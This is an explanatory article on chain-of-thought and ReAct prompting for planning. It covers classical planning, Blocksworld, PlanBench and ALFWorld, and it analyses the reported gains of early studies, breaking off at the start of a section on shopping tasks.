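# Chain-of-Thought and ReAct Prompting for Planning: How They Break Problems into Steps and What the Evidence Shows

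## What is a planning problem, and how is a plan checked?

Chain-of-thought and ReAct prompting are two techniques for getting a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to work through a task in steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In ReAct prompting, it alternates written thoughts with actions in an environment, such as a website, and reads the result of each action. Both techniques date from 2022, and researchers have credited both with helping models to plan, meaning to find a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Whether they do depends on what counts as a plan and how one decides that a plan works. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence several decades older than language models, defines both exactly.

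A prompt is the text a user gives the model. An exemplar is a solved example inside the prompt. Few-shot prompting means putting a few exemplars before the new problem so that the model can follow their pattern, while a zero-shot prompt contains none.

Studies of step-by-step prompting have often used fixed sets of school arithmetic and common-sense questions. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) object that such questions cannot be scaled up systematically, so they cannot show whether a model can extend a procedure from small cases to larger ones. The questions have also been online for years and may be in a model's training data. Planning problems avoid both difficulties because a short program can generate new instances of any size, and another program can check the answers. Human judges are a poor substitute for the checking program because they tend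 to accept a plausible plan even when one of its steps is impossible.

### States, actions and goals

Classical planning is the simplest version of the subject. Only the agent's own actions change the world, every action has a single known outcome, and the planner knows the starting situation completely. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If the current state is *s*, taking action *a* produces the new state

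*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) holds the facts that the action removes and add(*a*) the facts that it adds. A planning problem consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write it as a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *γ*, *s*₀, *G*⟩: a set of states, a set of actions, a function *γ* that gives the next state for each permitted pairing of state and action, an initial state, and the set of states that satisfy the goal. Where an action's preconditions fail, *γ* has no value at all.

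The standard illustration is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. It has four actions:

- Pick up a block from the table. The hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing sits on it.
- Put down on the table the block that the hand holds.
- Unstack a block from another block. The hand must be empty, and the upper block must be clear and really be on the lower one.
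- Stack the block in the hand on top of another block, which must be clear.

Planning researchers write such rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. In PDDL the stacking action looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
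```

The terms with question marks are slots for particular blocks, and each "not" in the last line marks a fact that the action deletes. The four actions make up a planning domain. Adding a list of blocks, an initial state and a goal gives one problem instance, and the same domain can produce any number of instances. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of blocks. Five blocks can stand on the table in 501 arrangements, and ten blocks in almost 59 million.

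### Following a plan step by step

Suppose a red block sits on a blue block and the goal is to have the blue block on the red one. This takes four actions. A validator, the program that checks plans, starts from the list of facts that describes the initial state. For each action in turn, it checks whether the preconditions hold and then updates the list.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
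|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | red on blue; blue on table; red clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack red from blue | red on blue, red clear, hand empty: all hold | holding red; blue on table; blue clear |
| 2 | put down red | holding red: holds | red and blue on table; both clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up blue | blue on table, blue clear, hand empty: all hold | holding blue; red on table; red clear |
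| 4 | stack blue on red | holding blue, red clear: both hold | blue on red; red on table; blue clear; hand empty |

The last state contains the goal, so the plan works. If the plan left out step 2, the hand would still be holding the red block after the first action, and the next action would be to pick up the blue one. That requires an empty hand, so the validator would stop there and reject the whole plan, even if the remaining steps were sensible.

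A plan is *executable* if every action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it. It is *valid* if it is executable and achieves the goal. Steps 1 and 2 alone form an executable plan that is not valid, since they leave both blocks on the table. A valid plan is *optimal* if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. When all actions have the same cost, an optimal plan is one with the fewest steps. The four-step plan is optimal because moving the red block off the blue one takes two actions and moving the blue block takes two more. Picking the red block up again after step 2 and putting it back down would give a six-step plan that is still valid but not optimal. Most studies of language models count valid plans without requiring them to be the shortest.

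The most commonly used validator is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for an international planning competition, where the competing programs produced several thousand plans, too many to check by hand (*VAL*, 2004). VAL also reports why a plan failed. In the examples in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), its report, put into English, gives the number of the faulty step, the action, and the precondition that failed. For the shortened plan above, it would give step 2, "pick up the blue block", and "the hand is empty".

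VAL is software and can contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found planning problems for which VAL accepted faulty plans, and they wrote a replacement that they proved correct with a theorem prover. VAL's verdicts on elaborate domains therefore call for some care. This matters much less for Blocksworld, where the rules fit on half a page and a reader can check any verdict by hand.

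### How hard is it to find a plan?

Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps. Finding a plan can be far harder, depending on the domain and on whether any valid plan is enough.

Any solvable Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, show that this method needs at most 2*m* moves for *m* blocks and that a computer can produce the plan in time proportional to the size of the problem. They count carrying a block from one place to another as one move. In the four-action version, each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it, so the maximum is 4*m* actions.

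The recipe can waste moves. Suppose that in a tower of five blocks, only the top block is out of place, and it belongs on the table. One move solves the problem, but dismantling the tower and rebuilding the lower four blocks takes seven. A more careful method leaves a block alone if it and every block beneath it are already in place. If *q* of the *m* blocks start in place, each of the others must move at least once. Gupta and Nau's algorithm makes at most 2(*m* − *q*) moves, so its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest. Stechly and colleagues wrongly attribute this guarantee to the plain recipe, which takes seven times as many moves as necessary in the example above. Methods of this kind are also fast. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, by Slaney and Thiebaux, reports programs that handle ten thousand blocks in a second.

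Gupta and Nau prove that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of its size. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks. Suppose block A is on C and block B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can move straight to its destination because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go on the table first. With a single deadlock, it doesn't matter which block that is, but in a large problem the deadlocks overlap, and moving one block to the table may resolve several. Choosing the block that resolves the most deadlocks doesn't always give a shortest plan. In one of their examples, that choice leads to at least 16 moves when 15 would be enough.

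*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) considers planning in any domain whose states are finite lists of true-or-false facts. It shows that deciding whether a valid plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most as a power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. Theorists generally assume that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. One source of the difficulty is that the shortest plan may be exponentially long. The memory needed stays manageable because a program doesn't have to store the whole plan. To check whether some plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, it can try every possible halfway state and repeat the check for each half, holding no more than about log *N* states at once. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if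 no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

Worst cases like these do not excuse a failure to produce some valid Blocksworld plan, because a child could follow a correct procedure for doing so, and a user can write that procedure out in full in an exemplar.

### The test beds

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is the main collection of classical planning problems for language models. It began with Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. A generator draws random initial states and goals in PDDL, and a translator turns them into sentences using a fixed English template for each kind of fact and action. The prompt contains the rules of the domain, usually one solved instance, and then a new initial state and goal. PlanBench parses the model's answer back into PDDL and passes it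 to a validator. If PlanBench cannot extract a plan, it counts the answer as wrong, so a score can reflect formatting mistakes as well as planning mistakes.

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld instances and 285 Logistics instances. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the Blocksworld instances are small, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. PlanBench also includes tasks other than writing a plan, such as predicting the state that a series of actions produces, judging somebody else's plan, and replanning after an unexpected change.

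A model might do well on such problems because it has read a great deal about blocks and trucks. To test for this, PlanBench includes obfuscated domains, which keep the rules but change the names. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", stacking becomes "overcome" and unstacking becomes "feast". One block being on another becomes "object a craves object b", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". An earlier version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces the "Mystery" name to a disguised transport domain by the planning researcher Drew McDermott. Another version of the test uses random strings of letters and digits as names. The original and disguised domains are the same problem for a conventional planning program, so any drop in a model's score must come from the wording. The model could have been relying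 on associations with the familiar words instead of the rules, or it could be misreading sentences like "object a craves object b".

Blocksworld, Logistics and their disguised versions are fully observable, meaning that the prompt contains every fact about the initial state, so the model can write a complete plan before any action is taken. Two other test beds, which are prominent in the work on ReAct, are not fully observable.

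ALFWorld simulates a household in text. The agent reads a description of a room and types commands, such as going to a cabinet, opening it or taking a mug. There are six types of task: putting an object in a given place, putting two objects there, cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. The agent has to search because the description does not say where the objects are and it cannot see into a closed drawer. Knowing that a mug is more likely to be in a kitchen cabinet than in a bathroom bin helps. An impossible command normally only uses up a turn, whereas a single impossible action makes a PlanBench plan invalid.

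WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. The agent receives a request for an item with certain features below a certain price, types search terms, opens product pages, selects options such as size and colour, and buys something. The environment scores the purchase by how well it matches the request. The agent sees one page at a time. The task mostly requires phrasing searches and reading product descriptions closely, and few actions depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

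Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues divide planning into two parts: knowing which actions are available and what they do, and ordering those actions so that they do not undo one another. Blocksworld prompts supply all of the knowledge, so the task tests the ordering. ALFWorld and WebShop depend much more on knowledge, search and reading. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues observe that failures in household and web environments may come from perception, a brittle interface or missing knowledge as easily as from bad planning, and that a success does not show that every action was permissible. An agent may therefore score higher on ALFWorld or WebShop because it searches or reads better, without being any better at ordering actions.

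## How do chain-of-thought and ReAct break a planning problem into steps?

An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs each question with its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of reasoning between the question and the answer. In one exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The reasoning shows that the cans hold 6 balls and adds 5 and 6 before the answer, 11, is given. Given several such exemplars, a sufficiently large model writes out its own reasoning for a new question. The technique involves no training. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them for four of their five sets of arithmetic questions.

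A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer therefore becomes part of the input for that answer. The order matters. When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer in the examples in their prompt, accuracy on school arithmetic was about the same as with no reasoning.

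*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which uses no exemplars. The first prompt adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model writes out its reasoning. A second prompt repeats the question and the reasoning and ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. The first prompt uses the same sentence for every kind of task. This is a disadvantage for planning, because an exemplar can demonstrate a procedure, such as dismantling a tower from the top down, while the instruction leaves the model to come up with one.

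### What a written step can do

Wei and colleagues argue that a chain of thought lets a model decompose a problem into intermediate steps and spend more computation on problems that need more of them. In planning, a written step can do at least three different jobs:

- Split the goal into subgoals. To put a clean mug on a shelf, an agent has to find a mug, wash it and carry it to the shelf.
- Track the state, by writing down which facts hold after an action. One of Wei and colleagues' exemplars does this for a coin: it counts how many people flipped the coin and works out which side is up.
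- Justify the next action. In another of their exemplars, a user asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit. The reasoning is that the user wants something to eat and that an energy bar is not a fruit.

The robot exemplar then lists the actions: find the bar, pick it up, find the user, put the bar down. The reasoning is used to choose which object to fetch, and the actions follow with no reasoning steps between them. So a chain-of-thought prompt can produce a plan without breaking the plan into parts.

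A model can also do one of these jobs well and another badly. It might produce sensible subgoals but get the blocks' positions wrong, or describe every state correctly but choose actions that don't bring the plan closer to the goal.

### Stating the subgoals first

In two later methods, the model lists the subgoals first. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, least-to-most prompting. Its first prompt contains examples of breaking a problem into easier ones. The model then solves the easier problems in sequence, and each new prompt includes the answers so far. One test task is to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "think, machine, learning", the model first handles "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then only has to add the "g" from "learning". An ordinary chain-of-thought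 example works through all three words from scratch.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, get a similar effect from an instruction alone. In 100 arithmetic answers from zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, they found a missing step in 12, a calculation error in 7 and a misunderstanding of the question in 27. To reduce missing steps, they tell the model to "first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", then carry out the plan step by step. In a longer version, they also tell it to extract the relevant variables and calculate intermediate results. The "plan" here is an outline for answering a question and has no preconditions that a validator could check.

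Both methods work best when later steps don't undo subproblems already solved. With the list of words, adding a letter at the end never changes the letters already there, but actions in the physical world often undo the results of earlier ones.

### Thoughts and actions in ReAct

A chain-of-thought answer contains the whole plan before anyone carries out any of it, which is offline planning. ReAct prompting is a form of online planning, in which the agent chooses its actions one at a time while acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, define it as a small change to the standard description of an agent. At time *t* the agent has a context

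*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

the record of everything it has observed and done so far. A policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. Normally the action comes from a set *A* of commands that the environment accepts. ReAct enlarges the set to

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*,

where *L* is the space of language. When the agent picks something from *L*, it writes a thought. A thought does not change the environment and returns no observation. It only extends the context: *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ). A thought can therefore help only through its influence on the text that the model writes later.

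In the household game ALFWorld, the agent types a thought as a command beginning with "think:", and the game returns "OK." whatever the thought contains, even if it is false.

Because *L* is unlimited, an agent trained from scratch would be unlikely to learn which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore use a pretrained language model, Google's PaLM-540B, and leave its weights unchanged. Each exemplar records a person solving a task, including the person's commands, the environment's responses and the thoughts the person typed along the way. For the comparison condition, Act-only prompting, they delete the thoughts from the same records, although the Act-only prompt for cleaning tasks printed in their appendix still contains one thought.

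How often the agent writes a thought depends on the task. For questions whose answers lie in two or more Wikipedia articles, Yao and colleagues use dense thoughts, one before every action. The agent can search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. One exemplar question is about the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought lists what to look up and in which order. Later thoughts identify the name "High Plains" in an article, change the search when that name turns out to be ambiguous, and take the answer from the last page. Household tasks can take more than 50 commands, many of them routine, so their exemplars contain sparse thoughts and the model decides when to write one.

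### One household episode

Yao and colleagues list four uses for sparse thoughts in ALFWorld: splitting the goal into subgoals, tracking which subgoals are complete, choosing the next one, and using common sense about where an object probably is and what to do with it. All four appear in an episode where the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop.

| Thought, in summary | Use | Commands that follow |
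|---|---|---|
| Find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop | Splits the goal | None |
| Find a knife first; cabinets, drawers and countertops are likely places; start with cabinet 1 | Next subgoal; common sense | Visits six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops, and sees a knife on the second countertop |
| The knife is found; take it | Completed subgoal; next subgoal | Takes the knife |
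| The knife is in hand; go to the sink and clean it | Completed subgoal; next subgoal | Goes to the sink and cleans the knife |
| The knife is clean; put it on countertop 1 | Completed subgoal; next subgoal | Goes to the countertop and puts the knife down |

The ReAct example has five thoughts and 16 commands. The thoughts track the state only roughly, noting that a knife has been found, then taken, then cleaned. The game keeps track of the full state and works out what each command does, which a model writing a chain-of-thought plan has to do itself.

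The agent searched less carefully than a reader would expect from its thoughts. Three of the cabinets and all three drawers were closed, and the agent walked past them without opening any. It succeeded because a knife happened to be lying in the open. The model also did not have to invent the split into subgoals, because the first thought in one of the human-written exemplars for cleaning tasks is the same sentence with a lettuce instead of the knife and a dining table instead of the countertop.

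An Act-only agent found the knife in the same kitchen with its second command. It then tried to clean the knife at a countertop instead of the sink, and the game returned "Nothing happens." It repeated the same useless commands until the end of the record. Yao and colleagues believe that with a thought, the agent would have identified going to the sink as the next subgoal. That is plausible, but one pair of runs cannot establish it, and thoughts do not prevent loops. In a third run on the same task, the thoughts mostly restated the current aim, such as "I need to find a clean knife", and the agent treated the first knife it found as clean. It put the unwashed knife on a countertop and then repeatedly tried to put it there again. Repeated thoughts and actions were also a frequent error in the question-answering tests.

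### The Sussman anomaly

In the kitchen example, the subgoals come in a natural order and do not interfere with one another. Subgoals can interfere even in a problem with only three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The obvious way to split the problem is to achieve one of these two conditions and then the other.

Suppose the planner starts by putting A on B. It takes C off A, puts C on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. To put B on C, it must then take A off B, which undoes the first goal. If the planner instead starts by putting B on C, that takes only two actions because C is already clear, but A is then underneath both blocks and cannot move until they come off.

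Six actions solve the problem:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | holding C; A and B on table, both clear |
| 2 | put down C | all three on table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up B | holding B; A and C on table, both clear |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
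| 5 | pick up A | holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

The first two actions clear A, which is part of getting A onto B. The planner then leaves that subgoal to put B on C, and returns to it to put A on B. No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Sussman, in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, came across the problem while working on HACKER, a program that improved with practice, and planning researchers still call it the Sussman anomaly. *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver* (Tate, 1975) describes a class of "interaction problems", in which plans for separate goals clash when a program joins them end to end. With the blocks, separate plans for putting A on B and B on C fail in either order, because the second plan soon calls for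 a block that is no longer clear. Swapping the contents of two computer registers is another example, because copying the first into the second destroys the value that the first one needs.

A planner that keeps checking both conditions can still reach the goal one subgoal at a time, but it wastes actions. *Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes, gives a valid ten-action plan that starts with the subgoal of putting A on B. The planner stacks A on B, takes it off again, puts B on C and then puts A back on B. Starting with B on C, and always completing one subgoal before turning to the other, also produces a valid plan but takes fourteen actions.

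Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed fixing this by leaving the steps partly unordered, so that the program does not commit too early to an order for the subgoals. For the blocks, choosing better subgoals also works. C has to end up on the table, although the goal does not mention it. A planner that aims for C on the table, then B on C, then A on B never has to undo anything. The general Blocksworld recipe of unstacking everything first gives exactly the six actions above. So it matters a great deal which subgoals the model writes down and in what order, and a prompt that only asks for steps specifies neither.

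A successful chain-of-thought answer might read:

> C must be at the bottom of the tower. C is on A, so take C off A and put it on the table. Now all three blocks are on the table and clear. B belongs on C, so pick up B and stack it on C. Now A and B are clear. A belongs on B, so pick up A and stack it on B. The plan is: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

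The opening sentence sets the order of the subgoals, the sentences beginning with "Now" track the state, and the clauses about where a block belongs give the reason for the next action. If the model had put A on B first, it could then have written that it picks up B with A still on top. Nothing outside the model would have stopped it from continuing to a complete but impossible plan.

A ReAct run could start with that same poor choice and recover. In its first thought, the agent splits the goal and chooses A on B as the first subgoal. It unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B, reading the new state after each action. In its second thought, it notes that A is on B and chooses B on C as the next subgoal. It tries to pick up B, but the action fails because A is on top. If the agent correctly identifies this reason in a third thought, it can reach the goal in six more actions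 by taking A off B, putting A down, picking up B, stacking B on C, picking up A and stacking A on B.

The run contains ten successful actions and one failed command, which would use up only one turn in ALFWorld but would make the whole plan fail in PlanBench. Recovery also depends on the agent being able to reverse its actions. It always can in Blocksworld, but an agent that has bought the wrong item in WebShop can take no further action.

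### Why written steps could help

One argument for writing out steps is based on how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, computes. To produce each token, it passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Many operations can run in parallel within a layer, but the number that can run one after another is fixed, however long the problem is. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a model that writes intermediate results can carry out a longer chain of dependent operations.

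In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyze how much a given number of intermediate tokens adds to what a transformer can compute on an input of length *n*.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel computations |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
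| About *n* | Anything that a finite-state machine can do, and some more |
| A power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. If widely held conjectures in complexity theory are correct, transformers without intermediate tokens cannot imitate all such machines. The positive results assume a slight change to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer refers back to earlier text.

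In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume one of the same conjectures and prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length unless its size grows faster than any power of the length. A five-layer transformer of constant size can do it by writing out the calculation one operation at a time. They attribute the difference to "effective depth", which grows with the number of written steps because each output goes back in as input. They prove a similar result for dynamic programming, which solves a series of subproblems using the answers to earlier ones. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises related work by Li and colleagues, who found that written steps let a transformer with few layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

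These theorems apply less directly to planning than to arithmetic. The answer to a sum is a few tokens long, so direct prompting leaves almost no room for intermediate results. A plan is longer, and even with direct prompting the model writes it action by action and can use the earlier actions when choosing the later ones. Writing out reasoning first matters most for the opening actions, which the model would otherwise have to choose before writing anything. In the Sussman anomaly, for example, picking up B is the wrong first action.

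A program can also track the state in Blocksworld without going through the states in order. A fact holds after a series of valid actions if the last action to affect it made it true, or if it held at the start and no action affected it, so the program can check each fact separately. Writing out the states may still make the job easier for a real model, but the theorems do not show that the model needs to do so.

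The class P in the last row of the table also limits which planning problems a transformer can solve with a chain of thought of polynomial length. The recipe for finding a valid Blocksworld plan runs in polynomial time, so a transformer could in principle write out its steps. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, and deciding whether a plan exists in an arbitrary domain is PSPACE-complete. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no transformer can solve every instance of either problem with a chain of thought of that length.

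Theorems of this kind show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a prompt triggers the right computation. Feng and colleagues explicitly leave aside how prompting triggers the reasoning, and the small models in their experiments learned the steps from many training examples.

In one test of prompting, Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning in their exemplars with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. This gave the model extra tokens before its answer but no intermediate results, and it did about as well as it had with neither reasoning nor dots. The content of the steps evidently matters, at least in arithmetic.

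### Search and accumulating errors

A program that searches for a plan keeps a record of the choices it has not yet tried. When one series of actions fails, it returns to an earlier state and tries another. A systematic search of a finite problem will eventually find a plan if there is one. Chain-of-thought and ReAct prompting include no such record. A model can write that a step was a mistake and start again, but neither method makes it do so, and the short exemplars that Wei and colleagues print reach the answer without a wrong step. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites work by Saparov and He that found models to be "greedy reasoners", which struggle to explore more than one line of reasoning. Saparov and He's work predates models trained to produce long reasoning.

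In ReAct, the agent can at least tell from a failed command that something is wrong, but it still has to work out what. ALFWorld, for example, returns only "Nothing happens." without a reason. To backtrack, the agent has to take further actions in the environment, whereas a search program can abandon a sequence of actions without having to undo anything.

Small error rates compound over the steps of a plan if the model doesn't correct its mistakes. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that gets 98% of its steps right would complete a 30-step plan only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). To complete 90% of such plans, it could make no more than about one error in 285 steps. If the same 98% model noticed and corrected half of its errors, it would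 complete the 30-step plan about 74% of the time.

The assumption that *p* stays the same is doubtful. In Zhou and colleagues' last-letter task, the exemplars contained lists of two and three words. Chain-of-thought prompting was 84.2% accurate on four-word lists and 31.8% accurate on twelve-word lists. If every word had carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy on the twelve-word lists would have been about 60%. Least-to-most prompting fell less, from 94.0% to 74.0%, but a constant risk per word would have given 83%. With both methods, the risk per word grew with the length of the list, so an error rate measured on short plans may underestimate the error rate on long ones.

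## What gains did the early studies report?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested chain-of-thought and ReAct prompting on robot instructions, household games, online shopping, Blocksworld and travel itineraries. The reported gains ranged from zero to 26 percentage points, depending heavily on what the researchers compared. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these studies, so the scores are out of date.

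### Instructions for a robot

The paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting includes one planning task. Wei and colleagues took 120 instructions from SayCan, a project in which a language model proposes actions for a robot. The model had to turn each instruction into a series of actions from a fixed set. Wei and colleagues chose six exemplars and wrote a chain of thought for each. In the comparison condition, the exemplars gave only the instruction and the plan.

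| Model | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Change in tasks solved, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | 80.8% | 91.7% | +13 |
| GPT-3 175B | 81.7% | 87.5% | +7 |
| Codex | 85.8% | 88.3% | +3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 43.3% | 46.6% | +4 |
| UL2 20B | 20.0% | 41.7% | +26 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 20.8% | 9.2% | −14 |

Failures by PaLM-540B, the largest model, fell from 23 to 10. On arithmetic, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or more. On the robot task, however, the score of UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, more than doubled.

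The gain also depended on who wrote the reasoning. Two other members of the team wrote their own chains of thought for the same exemplars, and PaLM-540B scored 88.3% with one set and 85.0% with the other. Across the three sets, the improvement over direct prompting ranged from 4 to 11 points. When the reasoning came after the plan, too late to influence it, the model still scored 83.3%, only two tasks fewer than with the lowest-scoring set. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots lowered the score to 74.2%.

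The technique helped, but this was not a demanding test of ordering actions. In the energy bar exemplar, the reasoning only determines which object to fetch. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* argues that most reported planning successes by language models are cases like this, where the model knows suitable actions and either the actions hardly interfere with one another or the judges are forgiving.

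### ReAct in the household game

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B on 134 ALFWorld games. They had three human-written exemplars for each of the six task types and put two in each prompt. Choosing two of the three, in either order, gives six possible prompts per task type, so they ran six trials with thoughts and six matching Act-only trials.

The best ReAct trial succeeded in 71% of the games and the best Act-only trial in 45%. In their abstract, Yao and colleagues claim an advantage of 34 points over earlier methods, which is the difference between ReAct's 71% and the 37% of BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. They left a stronger agent by Micheli and Fleuret, a GPT-2 model trained on 3,553 games, out of the comparison because it was trained on all six types of task together.

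The best of six trials overstates ReAct's typical performance. Across all six, ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst trial scored 48%. Users can't know in advance which pair of exemplars will do best on the test games, so someone who writes two exemplars should expect a score close to the average. Chance explains part of the difference between the best trial and the average, but some exemplars were also better than others. If the six prompts had been equally good and their scores had varied independently, the best would have been about 5 points above the average instead of 14.

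The comparison with Act-only prompting is more reliable. Yao and colleagues do not give an Act-only average, but they report that ReAct's relative advantage across six matched trials ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%. That implies an Act-only average of about 35%, which is about 22 points below ReAct's. This gap is only slightly smaller than the 26 points between each method's best trial. Even the worst ReAct trial beat the best Act-only trial, though only by about four games.

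The results for each type of task are less even:

| Type of task | Act-only, best of six | ReAct, best of six | ReAct, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 88% | 92% | 65% |
| Clean an object, then put it somewhere | 42% | 58% | 39% |
| Heat an object, then put it somewhere | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| Cool an object, then put it somewhere | 67% | 86% | 76% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 72% | 78% | 55% |
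| Put two objects somewhere ("Pick 2") | 41% | 41% | 24% |
| All games | 45% | 71% | 57% |

The Act-only scores for the six types average 64%, yet the best Act-only trial reached only 45% overall. The mix of games cannot explain this, because ReAct's six averages have a mean of 57%, which matches its overall average, so the types must carry roughly equal weight. The best scores for the different types must therefore come from different trials. If a user could pick the best prompt for each type, ReAct would lead by about 75% to 64%, a gap of 11 points instead of 26. Both percentages are too high as forecasts, because each type has only about 22 games and a prompt can easily score best by luck. Still, unsuitable exemplars caused much of the Act-only agent's low overall score.

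ReAct's gains were largest, between 16 and 22 points, on tasks where the agent had to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it down. Thoughts that name the next subgoal could plausibly help there. If so, they should also help on tasks with two objects, where the agent has to remember that it has delivered one and still needs the other, but the best scores on those tasks were equal. There were so few games of each type that a single game moves a score by 4 or 5 points, so the ranking of the types is uncertain.

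The exemplars also always matched the type of task. An agent that had to heat something saw two records of a person heating something, including how the person split the goal into subgoals. The experiment therefore shows that thoughts help a model follow a split already demonstrated in the prompt, but not whether the model could find one for an unfamiliar kind of task. Other researchers later varied how closely the exemplars matched the task.

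### Thoughts that only restate the situation

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues tested whether an agent needs the full variety of thoughts. They rewrote the thoughts in the exemplars to resemble those of Inner Monologue, an earlier robot system that feeds descriptions of the scene back to the language model. The new exemplars still showed the agent how to break down its current goal and name the subgoal it was working on, but not how to decide that a subgoal was complete, choose the next one or guess where an object might be.

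This agent reached 53% in its best trial and averaged 48%. It trailed full ReAct by 18 points when comparing best trials, but by only 9 on average. On cleaning tasks, its best score was higher than ReAct's, at 68% against 58%. Act-only prompting averaged about 35%, so the restricted thoughts seem to account for more than half of ReAct's average advantage over it. Yao and colleagues still saw the restricted agent misjudge when it had finished a subgoal and struggle to work out where an object would be.

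They also show one failed ReAct game in which a person edited two of the agent's thoughts, deleting a false sentence from one and adding hints to the other, after which the agent completed the task. At least in that game, the agent's later actions evidently depended on the content of its thoughts.

### Shopping, factual questions and other models

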